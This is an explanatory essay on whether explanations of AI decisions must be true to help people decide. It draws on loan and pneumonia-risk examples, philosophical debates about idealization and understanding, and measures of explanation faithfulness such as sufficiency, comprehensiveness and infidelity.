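# Must an Explanation of an AI Decision Be True to Help People Decide?

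## What an explanation of an AI decision claims, and the ways it can be false

An explanation of an AI decision is a statement that comes with an AI system's output and gives a reason for it. Banks use AI systems to score loan applications, hospitals use them to estimate a patient's risk, and American courts use them to predict whether the police will arrest a defendant again. Someone then has to act on the output, which comes as advice to refuse the loan, send the patient home or set bail.

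People have wanted explanations of AI decisions for about as long as AI systems have existed. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a large explanation component, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues recount in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2026). MYCIN worked from written rules, so it could show a doctor the rule it had applied. Most current systems have no such rules. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if it is proprietary. A deep neural network is a black box because of its complexity, while COMPAS, the commercial tool that many American courts use to predict re-arrest, is one because its maker does not publish the formula.

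Some models, such as short decision trees, need no separate explanation because a reader can trace any case through them by hand. For a black box, developers usually use a post-hoc explanation, which a second piece of software or the model itself produces after the fact. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards institute NIST, notes that many post-hoc methods need no access to the inside of the model. They feed it chosen inputs and record the outputs. A local explanation covers a single decision or a few, and a global one covers the model's behaviour as a whole.

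### One refused loan, five explanations

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year, missed two card payments last spring and started a new job a year ago. The bank could send any of the following explanations.

- A *feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its influence on the output. "Starting score +0.8; missed payments −0.9; income −0.6; time in job +0.2. Total −0.5, and we lend above zero."
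- A *rationale* picks out the part of the input that mattered, often a few words of text. "The model relied on the words 'two payments missed' in your credit file."
- A *counterfactual* names a change to the input that would have changed the output. "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan."
- A *surrogate model* is a simpler model that imitates the black box. "The model behaves much like this rule: refuse anyone who has missed a payment and earns under £40,000."
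- A *self-explanation* is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. "I declined the application because the repayments would take too much of the applicant's income."

The numbers in a feature attribution often come from SHAP, a method based on an idea from game theory. It treats the features as members of a team and credits each one with the average change it makes to the prediction as the members join in different orders. The credits add up to the difference between the starting score and the final one. The counterfactual and its figures come from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). In the paper's general form, the model returned score *p* because certain variables had the values *v*, and it would have returned *p′* if those variables had had the values *v′* and all others had stayed the same. Ideally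 *v′* differs from *v* as little as possible.

Different facts would refute each of these statements. If the model still refuses the same applicant at £45,000, the counterfactual is false. If the model never reads the field for time in job, the +0.2 in the attribution is false. The surrogate rule may be right about nine applicants in ten and wrong about this one. The self-explanation claims both that the model weighed the repayments against the income and that the repayments would take too much of it. The model could have weighed them even if the repayments would not take too much of the income, or they could take too much but the model refused the applicant for some other reason.

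Current research on credit often combines these forms. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) examines using language models to turn feature attributions into prose. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) asks language models to judge loans and give reasons, then checks those reasons against SHAP values. The check is useful but not final, because SHAP values are usually approximations. Martens and colleagues point out that running SHAP twice on the same decision can produce different lists of important features.

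### A model that counted asthma as good news

A medical project from the 1990s, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), shows how much a claim about a model can differ from a claim about the world. Researchers trained several models to predict the probability that a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) A third method learned if-then rules from the data. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

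The team took the rule to the doctors, who regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's later account of the episode, the doctors thought it over and said that it "probably was a true pattern in the data". Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. The features in the dataset covered the patient's history, examination and test results, but not the care that followed. A hospital that used the low scores to send asthmatic patients home would have taken away the treatment that had made the scores low. The doctors inferred this causal explanation, and it fits what is known about asthma, but nobody tested it by withholding intensive care.

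The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to remove this pattern, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get aggressive treatment, which could lead a network to score pregnancy as protective. So the team chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

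Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and 46 features for each. They fitted a model that computes a risk score *s* as a sum:

*s* = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each *f*ⱼₖ covers a pair of features. The probability of death is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). Anyone can plot the curves and see what the model does with each feature. The model was also slightly more accurate than the alternatives (AUC 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression). The asthma term was negative again, and so were the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The 1990s project had missed those two, and Caruana and colleagues suspect they have a similar cause.

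"Asthma lowers the risk score" is therefore a true statement about this model, and a reader can check it on the graph. But it would be false to conclude that asthma protects patients with pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues warn against this inference because, although the explanations accurately describe how their models make predictions, the predictions are still based on correlation.

A third kind of statement, one that is true but omits the feature that decided the outcome, is more dangerous than either. In an invented example, a 72-year-old woman has asthma. The baseline and her other features add up to −2.0, which is a 12% risk of death. The asthma term subtracts another 0.5, which lowers the risk to 7.6%. If the hospital admits everyone above 10%, it sends her home only because of the asthma term. Now suppose the doctor reads, "Her breathing and temperature are close to normal and she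 has no cancer, so her risk is low." The facts and the medical reasoning are correct, but without any mention of her asthma, the doctor loses the best chance of noticing that something is wrong.

### Faithfulness, factual correctness, plausibility and the advice

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did or does. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as accuracy about the model's true reasoning process, while *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines it in terms of the model's behaviour for a particular input. An explanation can be faithful under one definition but not the other, because two models can give the same answers through different reasoning. Methods for measuring faithfulness also sometimes give conflicting results.

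Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, say that an explanation can leave out secondary factors and still be faithful, though less complete, as long as the factors it presents as decisive really were decisive. The account of the 72-year-old woman fails that test because it presents her breathing and temperature as enough for a low score, when they were not.

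An explanation has *factual correctness* if what it says about the world is true. Readers often infer claims about the world from explanations that describe only the model. A reader who trusts the model may well conclude something about lungs from "Asthma lowered the score." Martens and colleagues distinguish why the system denied the credit from why the applicant is not creditworthy, two questions that a refused applicant easily confuses. Wachter and colleagues make the same point about counterfactuals, which describe what a decision-maker believes and need not reflect reality. In their example, someone trusts a person for being a Capricorn. "Born a month later, you would not have been trusted" would accurately describe that belief without being evidence for astrology. Even a reliable model with a faithful explanation does not establish how the world works, as Oh and Jin (2026) argue for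 science in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*.

*Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader. It depends on the reader, so the same explanation may convince a patient but not a doctor. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems in which a separate component learns to write explanations from examples that people wrote. This training rewards text that resembles a human explanation, whether or not it matches the model's reasoning.

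The table gives four things that a doctor might read about a patient's pneumonia score, with the facts of each invented case in brackets.

| | Factually correct | Factually incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Her rapid breathing raised the score. It is a danger sign in pneumonia." (Both parts hold.) | "Her blood urea result lowered the score. Her kidneys are healthy." (Nobody ran the test. The data record a missing test as zero, the model scores zero as low risk, and her kidneys are failing.) |
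| **Unfaithful** | "Her asthma raised the score. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous." (The medicine is right, but the model lowered the score.) | "Her chest X-ray lowered the score. It shows no fluid around the lungs." (It does show fluid, and the drop came from the asthma term.) |

All four explanations would sound sensible to most doctors, so plausibility can't distinguish them. The bare statement that asthma lowered the score is faithful but sounds wrong. In the 1990s, the asthma rule surprised the people building the models, so they asked the doctors about it. If a program had explained the score with a medically sounder rule, as in the lower left cell, the team might have gone ahead with the neural networks.

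Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, and either can be wrong when the other is right. For example, a model may correctly recommend sending a patient home while the explanation cites a test the model didn't use, or wrongly recommend sending an asthmatic patient home while a faithful explanation shows why it did. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) counts an explanation as successful only if the prediction is accurate, the explanation is faithful and fits the user's needs, and the user understands it. That standard is too strict for one important purpose, because people need faithful explanations of wrong predictions to catch the mistakes.

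### Who uses explanations, and for what

Developers and auditors use explanations to find faults and fix the model, so they need faithfulness above all. The asthma rule was useful to them because it accurately reflected a false lesson the model had learned, and a more agreeable version would have been useless.

Refused applicants may want to contest the decision, or to get a different one next time. To help them get a different decision, a counterfactual has to be true of the model and stay true until they apply again. It does not matter whether an income of £45,000 really makes people repay. Contesting a refusal requires more than a true counterfactual. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have been approved with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan. The bank does not tell her that the model would also have approved her if she had been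 a man. Everything she reads is true, but it leaves out the reason that would let her challenge the bank.

Trainees use explanations to learn the task. A junior doctor who learns from the model that asthma is harmless in patients with pneumonia will endanger patients long after the hospital has replaced the model. For this use, factual correctness matters most, and a sound medical explanation could teach well even if it misdescribed how the model reached its decision.

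The hardest case is a person who must decide now whether to follow an AI's advice, such as a loan officer or a doctor. Meske and colleagues observed and interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, who wanted help that made sense for the patient they were caring for and never asked how an algorithm worked. Six people from one research partnership cannot represent everyone who works with AI, and the kind of explanation people want is not necessarily the kind that best helps them decide. Jacovi and Goldberg, by contrast, warn that a judge who sees a prediction of re-offending with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction, may be in the worst position of all if it does not. These cases leave open how much of an explanation must be true, and whether it must be true of the model or of the world, before it helps a person understand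 the advice and decide well.

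## Whether understanding requires true explanations: the philosophical argument

Philosophers were debating how much of an explanation must be true long before the question arose for AI, mostly using examples from physics and biology. They call a state of mind factive if a person can be in it only when its content is true. Knowledge is factive, for example, because nobody can know that a shop is open when it is shut. For explanations, *factivity* requires that both the explanation and what it explains be true. Philosophers disagree about whether understanding must meet this requirement.

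### The argument for truth

The modern debate starts with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which treats an explanation as an argument. Its conclusion, the *explanandum*, describes what happened. Its premises, the *explanans*, are general laws and statements about the particular case. For example, when a thermometer is plunged into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The laws are that glass and mercury expand when warmed, mercury much more than glass, and that glass conducts heat poorly. The glass warms and expands first, so the mercury has more room and sinks until the heat reaches it.

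Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The explaining statements (the explanans) must logically entail the description of what is being explained, include at least one law that the derivation needs, be testable by experiment or observation, and be true. They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the explanans, but rejected this because an explanation that fitted all the evidence in 1800 and failed a test in 1900 would then have been correct for a century and stopped being correct afterwards. It is more natural to say that it was never correct, although people once had good reason to believe it.

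The argument behind the truth condition has three steps.

1. An explanation says why something is so.
2. A false statement cannot say why it is so.
3. So a false explanation gives at most a feeling of understanding.

Few philosophers dispute step 1, though some think an explanation must do more. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik argues that it must also be able to produce understanding in the people who want it. A printout of every weight in a neural network might be entirely true and still not help a doctor understand the network's decision. So truth is not sufficient, but it could still be necessary.

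Ordinary speech supports step 2, since "The house burned down because of faulty wiring, but the wiring wasn't faulty" sounds incoherent. This example comes from *Non-Factive Understanding*, in which Doyle, Egan and colleagues argue against the truth requirement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* describes a similar example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone who blames an arsonist for a fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down. Doyle and colleagues reply that this may be a rule of everyday talk that scientists don't follow. An explanation with a false assumption can still show how the outcome would have changed under different conditions, which many theories treat as the core of explaining.

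Hempel argued for step 3. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes, he warned that an answer can resolve someone's perplexity and still be scientifically inadequate. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has described how people believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

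The argument is weaker than it looks because "a false explanation" is ambiguous. Most explanations contain several statements, and one false statement makes the explanation as a whole false. Suppose a fire report correctly identifies the wiring as the cause but gives the wrong year for its installation. The report as a whole is false, but readers can still learn from it why the house burned down. The three steps establish that the statement that explains the outcome must be true, but they don't rule out other statements being false, even ones that help.

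### A false assumption about gases

The standard example of a helpful falsehood is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, which relates the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of *n* moles of gas (*R* is a constant). Physicists can derive it by assuming that the particles of a gas do not interact. Doyle and colleagues go through the derivation. It begins with the partition function *Z*, which adds up exp(−*E*/*kT*) over every possible state of the gas, where *E* is the energy of the state and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. If the particles ignore one another, the sum for *N* particles splits into *N* identical factors, each proportional to the volume:

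*Z* = *V*ᴺ *f*(*T*)ᴺ / *N*!

Here *f*(*T*) contains everything that depends only on temperature. The pressure is *kT* times the rate at which ln *Z* changes with volume. Since ln *Z* equals *N* ln *V* plus terms without *V*, that rate is *N*/*V*, so *PV* = *NkT*. This is the ideal gas law, written for particles instead of moles. Without the assumption, *V*ᴺ is replaced by a sum over the positions of all the particles at once, and the derivation stops there.

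No real gas fits the assumption. Doyle and colleagues add that the assumption conflicts with the rest of the derivation, because particles have to interact a little for a gas to reach the equilibrium in which it has a definite pressure and temperature.

The van der Waals equation corrects for two of the things the assumption leaves out:

(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

The constant *a* represents the attraction between molecules and *b* the room they take up. For carbon dioxide, *a* is about 3.59 L²·atm/mol² and *b* about 0.0427 L/mol. The two equations give these pressures for one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 K:

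| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Ideal result too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.001 atm | 0.997 atm | 0.4% |
| 5 litres | 4.92 atm | 4.82 atm | 2% |
| 0.5 litres | 49.2 atm | 39.5 atm | 25% |

At 24.6 litres, the ideal gas law's error is too small to show on an ordinary pressure gauge. At 0.5 litres, the attraction between molecules lowers the pressure by about 14 atm and their size raises it by about 5 atm, but the law ignores both effects.

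The van der Waals equation is an approximation too. Physicists can get as close to the truth as they like with the virial expansion, which for one mole is

*PV*/*RT* = 1 + *B*/*V* + *C*/*V*² + …

*B* covers interactions between pairs of molecules, *C* between triplets, and so on. With the constants above, *B* = *b* − *a*/*RT*, or about −0.103 litres, which makes the *B*/*V* term −0.4% at 24.6 litres and −21% at 0.5 litres. So a physicist who uses the false assumption can say truthfully when it is safe to use and why.

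### A false assumption about nitrogen

Simplifying assumptions do not always work so well. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) compares the gas law with a model that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution, and asks which of the two AI explanations resemble. The paper builds on a suggestion by Fleisher and by Beisbart and Räz that the concept of idealization may be useful for AI explanations. To save computation, the RIVM modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The cut-off did not last, because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms.

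If a nature reserve lay 8 km from a motorway and 8 km from a farm, the model would attribute none of the reserve's nitrogen to the motorway, however heavy the traffic. In both the gas and the nitrogen case, scientists knowingly assumed something false to make a calculation easier. The cases differ in whether the false assumption changes the answer to the question someone is asking. The cut-off would have little effect on an estimate of how much nitrogen from a road lands on the field beside it, but it ruins a comparison between roads and farms, which a government needs when it decides whose emissions to cut.

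### Three kinds of understanding

Part of the disagreement about whether understanding requires truth comes from using the word "understanding" for several things. *Understanding-why* concerns a single fact, such as why the bank refused this loan. *Objectual understanding* concerns a whole subject or system, such as the bank's scoring model. *Functional understanding* is the ability to use something by predicting what it will do and working out which changes would alter the result.

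Philosophers usually include these abilities in the other kinds of understanding instead of naming them separately. Alison Hills lists six that a person needs to understand why something is so, including the ability to explain it in their own words and to draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Stephen Grimm describes an ability to work out how changing one part of a system would affect the rest. A car mechanic who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine has this ability.

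Understanding why something is the case is the kind of understanding that most clearly requires truth, and most philosophers consider this obvious. Lynne Rudder Baker disagrees and requires only that a person know what something is and make reasonable sense of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a self-proclaimed psychic who sees a stranger trip and believes he caused the fall. His friends have always humoured him, so he has some evidence for his powers. The fall makes sense to him, but few people would say he understands why the stranger fell.

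Objectual understanding comes in degrees, which leaves room for error. In *Explicating objectual understanding*, it depends on how well the person can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts and how well justified the person is in relying on it. A person must reach some threshold to count as understanding the subject at all. The philosopher Catherine Elgin describes a seven-year-old who thinks that humans descended from apes. This is strictly wrong, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape, but the child still understands evolution better than one who thinks humans did not evolve.

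Functional understanding requires true conclusions in the cases where a person will use it, and a false model can give them. An engineer who believes that gas particles never interact will predict the pressure at 24.6 litres almost perfectly. In the loan example, a broker might use the surrogate rule "refuse anyone who has missed a payment and earns under £40,000" to predict nine in ten of the bank's decisions. If the bank's model works differently, the broker can advise clients where to apply but does not understand why the bank refused any of them.

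### How much falsehood the rival views allow

Strict factivity says that understanding allows no false beliefs. It is implausible when applied to all of a person's beliefs about a subject, because an expert with one mistaken belief about a minor detail would not understand the subject. Doyle and colleagues know of no philosopher of understanding who has discussed the gas law and holds this view.

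A truth requirement on the explanation alone is easier to defend. Christopher Pincock, in *A Defense of Truth as a Necessary Condition on Scientific Explanation* (2020), argues that an idealization, a statement that scientists use while believing it false, typically serves some purpose other than representing the world. On this view, the assumption that gas particles do not interact resembles an instruction for doing the calculation, and the explanation consists of the true statements that remain. Physicists accept the assumption without believing it, and one who did believe it would understand gases less well.

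Potochnik disagrees about what the assumption does. Treating a gas as a collection of non-interacting points makes it look simpler than it is, which shows the reader that interactions do not stop the gas from fitting a simple pattern. A more accurate description can hide that pattern. When biologists use game theory to explain cooperation between species, they rely on the false assumption that traits spread in proportion to their success. With the real genetics included, the explanation would cover fewer cases and no longer show what bacteria and governments have in common. Potochnik also points out that scientists keep using such explanations when more accurate ones are available, which would be odd if truth were all they wanted.

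Jonathan Kvanvig takes the more moderate view that a person who understands a subject may have false peripheral beliefs about it, but their central beliefs must be true. This is one way to say that an explanation needs "enough" truth. On this view, experts who make small mistakes can still understand their subject, but a person with a coherent delusion does not, because their central beliefs would be false.

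It is hard to decide which beliefs are central. Copernicus held that the Earth travels around the Sun in a circle. The orbit is an ellipse, yet Copernicus surely understood the planets better than Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the center. Kvanvig's defenders could call the shape of the orbit peripheral, but they would need a reason other than wanting to credit Copernicus with understanding. They would also have to explain why a single false central belief should mean that someone has no understanding of a large subject.

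Quasi-factivists say instead that a falsehood can give some understanding, but that replacing it with something more accurate, or dropping it, would always give more. That fits the history of astronomy, where Kepler's ellipses improved on circular orbits. Doyle and colleagues argue that it does not fit gases. Physicists can derive the ideal gas law from the virial expansion without assuming that particles never interact. This derivation shows more clearly *why* interactions drop out at low density, but the simpler one shows more clearly *that* they do, and with much less calculation. The longer derivation also needs its own idealization, in which the volume and the number of particles go to infinity together.

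Elgin allows more falsehood than Kvanvig does. In *True Enough*, Elgin calls some models and thought experiments "felicitous falsehoods", which help because they display a feature they share with the facts. A paint sample can show a customer what jonquil yellow looks like even if its shade is slightly off. Astronomers can treat planets as points without size when they calculate orbits, an example from the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Elgin's later book, also called *True Enough*. A useful fiction qualifies only if the theory containing it has testable consequences, so that the facts can still defeat the theory. *Understanding and The Facts* (Elgin 2007) develops the best argument for this view, which is that science is full of idealizations, and a definition of understanding that excluded much of modern science would be a poor one.

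Michael Strevens offers a sharper rule that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the thing being explained. He calls the distorted details "explanatory irrelevancies" in a passage quoted in Collin Rice's *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. On this view, setting the interactions between particles to zero is a vivid way to tell the reader to ignore them. The rule permits the gas assumption at 24.6 litres but not at 0.5 litres, and it forbids the 5 km cut-off for any comparison between roads and farms.

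Rice objects, in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, that many of the best scientific models do not divide into an accurate part that explains and a distorted part that does not matter. In the gas derivation, for example, the factor *V*ᴺ comes directly from the false assumption, and everything later depends on it. But Strevens's rule can survive this objection if it applies to a model's results instead of its parts. The test is then whether a more accurate calculation would change the answer enough to matter. The virial expansion provides that calculation for gases, but the test is harder to apply when nobody has one.

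### Do the rival views rely on truth after all?

In *The Role Of Truth In Explanatory Understanding*, Petkov defends the requirement that explanations be true and makes three objections to views that drop it. First, these views cut themselves off from the main theories of explanation, which supply at least some of the standards for understanding. Second, some of the best-known views rely on a notion of partial truth without acknowledging it. Third, these views replace one standard with several others, which makes their judgements ad hoc.

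The charge about partial truth is the most serious. A paint sample helps the customer because it is nearly the right colour, and a sample of the wrong colour would be useless however cheap or convenient it was. *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* also interprets Elgin this way, treating the falsehoods as instruments that do not themselves provide understanding. Doyle and colleagues accept part of the point. They think a false assumption can be valuable because it leads people to truths, such as which factors are irrelevant.

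Liquid helium is Doyle and colleagues' hardest case for a defender of partial truth. Physicists can model it as a gas of non-interacting particles, although it is a liquid whose atoms interact strongly. The model predicts a change of state at 3.3 K. In experiments, helium becomes a superfluid, which flows without friction, at 2.17 K. Doyle and colleagues say that the description is not even approximately true, yet it correctly predicts that the change occurs. A defender of truth can answer that the model gets something important right, because large numbers of helium atoms can gather in the same quantum state. But no sentence in the model is nearly true in the way that "it is 3 o'clock" is nearly true at 3:01, so partial truth here has to mean truth about some features, not closeness overall.

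The complaint about ad hoc standards matters less in physics than it would in a bank. Doyle and colleagues list four benefits of idealization: easier calculation, showing what is irrelevant, explanation, and help in building new models. They give no rule for weighing these against each other. Physicists can manage without one because they know which assumptions are false and can check the results. A bank that chose its own balance between accuracy and simplicity would have a lot of freedom in what it told a rejected applicant, who could check very little of it.

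Even Potochnik, who wants philosophers to give up the truth requirement, thinks explanations undoubtedly need some kind of accuracy requirement. The disagreement is about which parts of an explanation must be accurate.

### What "enough true statements" could mean

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends sending home a man with pneumonia and gives ten statements in support. Nine are true but trivial, such as his height, the day he arrived and the name of his ward. The tenth is that his blood oxygen is normal, which would make it safe for him to leave, but it is actually dangerously low.

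The simplest reading of "enough" is a percentage of true statements. If nine of an explanation's ten statements are true, it scores 90% and passes any threshold up to that. The score depends on how the text is divided into statements, because "he is 58 and arrived on Tuesday" could count as one or two.

Weighting the statements by importance does better. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of statement *i*, and let *tᵢ* be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false:

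score = Σ *wᵢtᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

If each trivial statement has weight 1 and the one about oxygen has weight 16, the score is 9/25, or 36%. But the system could add thirty more true but trivial statements and raise the score to 39/55, or 71%, without making the patient any safer. Kvanvig's view avoids this problem because no number of true peripheral statements can make up for a false central one, but it still requires a way to identify which statements are central.

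On the third reading, an explanation is not true enough for a decision if correcting every false statement in it would change the best choice. Here the correction changes the best choice from "send him home" to "admit him", so the explanation fails, however many trivial statements surround the error.

On this reading, the size of an error matters less than whether it changes the decision. Suppose an engineer has to put a mole of carbon dioxide in a half-litre vessel. The ideal gas law predicts a pressure of 49 atm, and the van der Waals equation predicts 39. If the vessel can safely hold 45 atm, the ideal gas law's false assumption leads the engineer to reject a safe vessel. If it can hold 60 atm, the engineer accepts it using either equation, and the 25% error does no harm.

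An explanation can pass this test and still fail to provide understanding-why. A loan officer might read that the model refused an applicant for missed payments when the real reason was low income. If refusal was right in any case, the error does not affect the officer's decision, but the applicant may spend a year clearing the arrears and be refused again. An explanation that serves several decisions has to pass the test for each of them.

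The decision test should also cover omissions. Every statement in the explanation given to the 72-year-old woman with asthma was true, so it would score 100% whether the statements were counted equally or weighted in any way. It fails the decision test only if correcting an explanation includes adding omitted facts, in this case that the asthma term had lowered her score below the threshold for admission.

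Someone can apply the test only if they already know the truth or have a better approximation to compare with. Physicists have such an approximation in the virial expansion, but a doctor reading an explanation at the bedside usually has nothing comparable. The people who build or audit the system can make the comparison using past cases whose facts they know.

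## Faithfulness: when an explanation matches the model

The people who build or audit an AI system can check an explanation against the model by changing the input and running the model again. If a patient's asthma supposedly lowered her risk score, they can delete the asthma from her record and see whether the score rises. Researchers have developed many tests of faithfulness from this idea, but the same explanation can pass one test and fail another.

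### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that matches the model's reasoning process. Nobody has a readable record of that process, so researchers test for properties they think a faithful explanation would have. Jacovi and Goldberg traced the tests in use in 2020 to three assumptions, which they list without endorsing.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always agree, and a surrogate model is unfaithful to the extent that its decisions differ from the original's. The assumption is doubtful because two programs can agree on every possible text and still work differently. Suppose both give a text a high score if it contains word A or word B, but one looks for A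 first, the other looks for B first, and each stops as soon as it finds either word. When a text contains both words, only the first program uses A.

The *prediction assumption* is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation is suspect if it changes completely after a tiny change to the input that leaves the decision the same. But sometimes the reason for a decision changes even when the decision doesn't. For example, if someone replaces A with B in a text that contained only A, both programs return the same score for a new reason.

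The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps, which colour each word or pixel by its importance, rely on it, as do tests that delete the most important parts. The two programs violate it too, because deleting A makes no difference as long as B is there.

### Why approval is no test, and why faithfulness comes in degrees

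Jacovi and Goldberg's first rule is that researchers should not use people's opinions of an explanation to judge its faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by reading an explanation that it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. People's approval measures plausibility. For the same reason, researchers should not judge faithfulness by comparing explanations with the evidence that human experts marked as correct. When a model makes a mistake, a faithful explanation has to show the mistake.

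In principle, a completely unfaithful explanation can help people decide, so better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the model's answer when the highlights looked sensible and reject it when they looked silly. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

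The rule also covers models that developers call interpretable by design, which Rudin prefers to black boxes. Jacovi and Goldberg treat that label as a claim to verify. Language models use numbers called attention weights to combine information from different words. Researchers once considered these weights a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

Their second rule is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses information, and the two will differ on some inputs. A critic can nearly always find such an input, so if one counterexample were enough to reject a method, every method would be rejected. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs or even a single input. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language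 Models with Varied Explanations*, also describes explanations as simplified approximations, and concludes that no single measure of their quality is enough for every task. Jacovi and Goldberg left other researchers to work out how to measure the degree of faithfulness.

### Keeping or deleting the words that mattered

Two common measures apply to rationales. Both use the model's score *s* for the answer it originally gave, such as the probability of "refuse".

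*Sufficiency* measures how much the score drops when the model receives only the rationale. A small drop is good because it means the chosen words were enough to support the answer.

sufficiency loss = *s*(whole text) − *s*(rationale only)

*Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when someone deletes only the rationale. Here a large drop is good, because it means the answer depended on the chosen words.

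comprehensiveness = *s*(whole text) − *s*(text without the rationale)

DeYoung and colleagues introduced these measures in *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks in which people had marked the passages that supported each answer.

Suppose a model scores a text 0.9 if it contains A or B, and 0.1 otherwise. The text contains A, B and an irrelevant word C. The rationale {A} has a perfect sufficiency loss of 0, because A alone still gets 0.9, but it has the worst possible comprehensiveness, because B keeps the score at 0.9 when A is removed. The table compares this model with one that gives 0.9 only if both A and B are present.

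| Rationale | A *or* B: sufficiency loss | A *or* B: comprehensiveness | A *and* B: sufficiency loss | A *and* B: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| {C} | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The results for {A} are reversed in the second model, where A is necessary but not enough. {A, B} scores perfectly in both models, even though it doesn't show whether the model needed one word or both. The entire text would also score perfectly, so a comparison is fair only between rationales of similar length.

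### Predicting how the score will change

Researchers can measure the faithfulness of a feature attribution with *infidelity*. They alter the input in many ways, use the attribution to predict each change in the model's score, and average the squared errors, so a lower value means a more faithful attribution.

infidelity = average over *I* of [Σ φⱼ*I*ⱼ − (*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*))]²

Here φⱼ is the number the attribution gives feature *j*, and *Iⱼ* is the amount the researcher subtracts from that feature. In the A-or-B model, each word counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent. SHAP gives A and B 0.4 each, because whichever word is added first raises the score by 0.8 and the other adds nothing. If the researcher removes only A, this attribution predicts a drop of 0.4, but the score stays the same, so the squared error is 0.16. If the researcher removes both words, the predicted drop of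 0.8 is exactly right.

| Numbers for A and B | Infidelity, removing one word at a time | Infidelity, removing both | Infidelity, all three removals equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.27 and 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Each of the three attributions is the best in one column. A researcher who removes one word at a time will conclude that the perfect attribution gives both words zero, even though the model's score depended only on them. Yeh and colleagues, who proposed the measure in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), found that many existing explanation methods each minimize infidelity for some choice of alterations. So the developer of one of those methods could make it look best by choosing the alterations that suit it.

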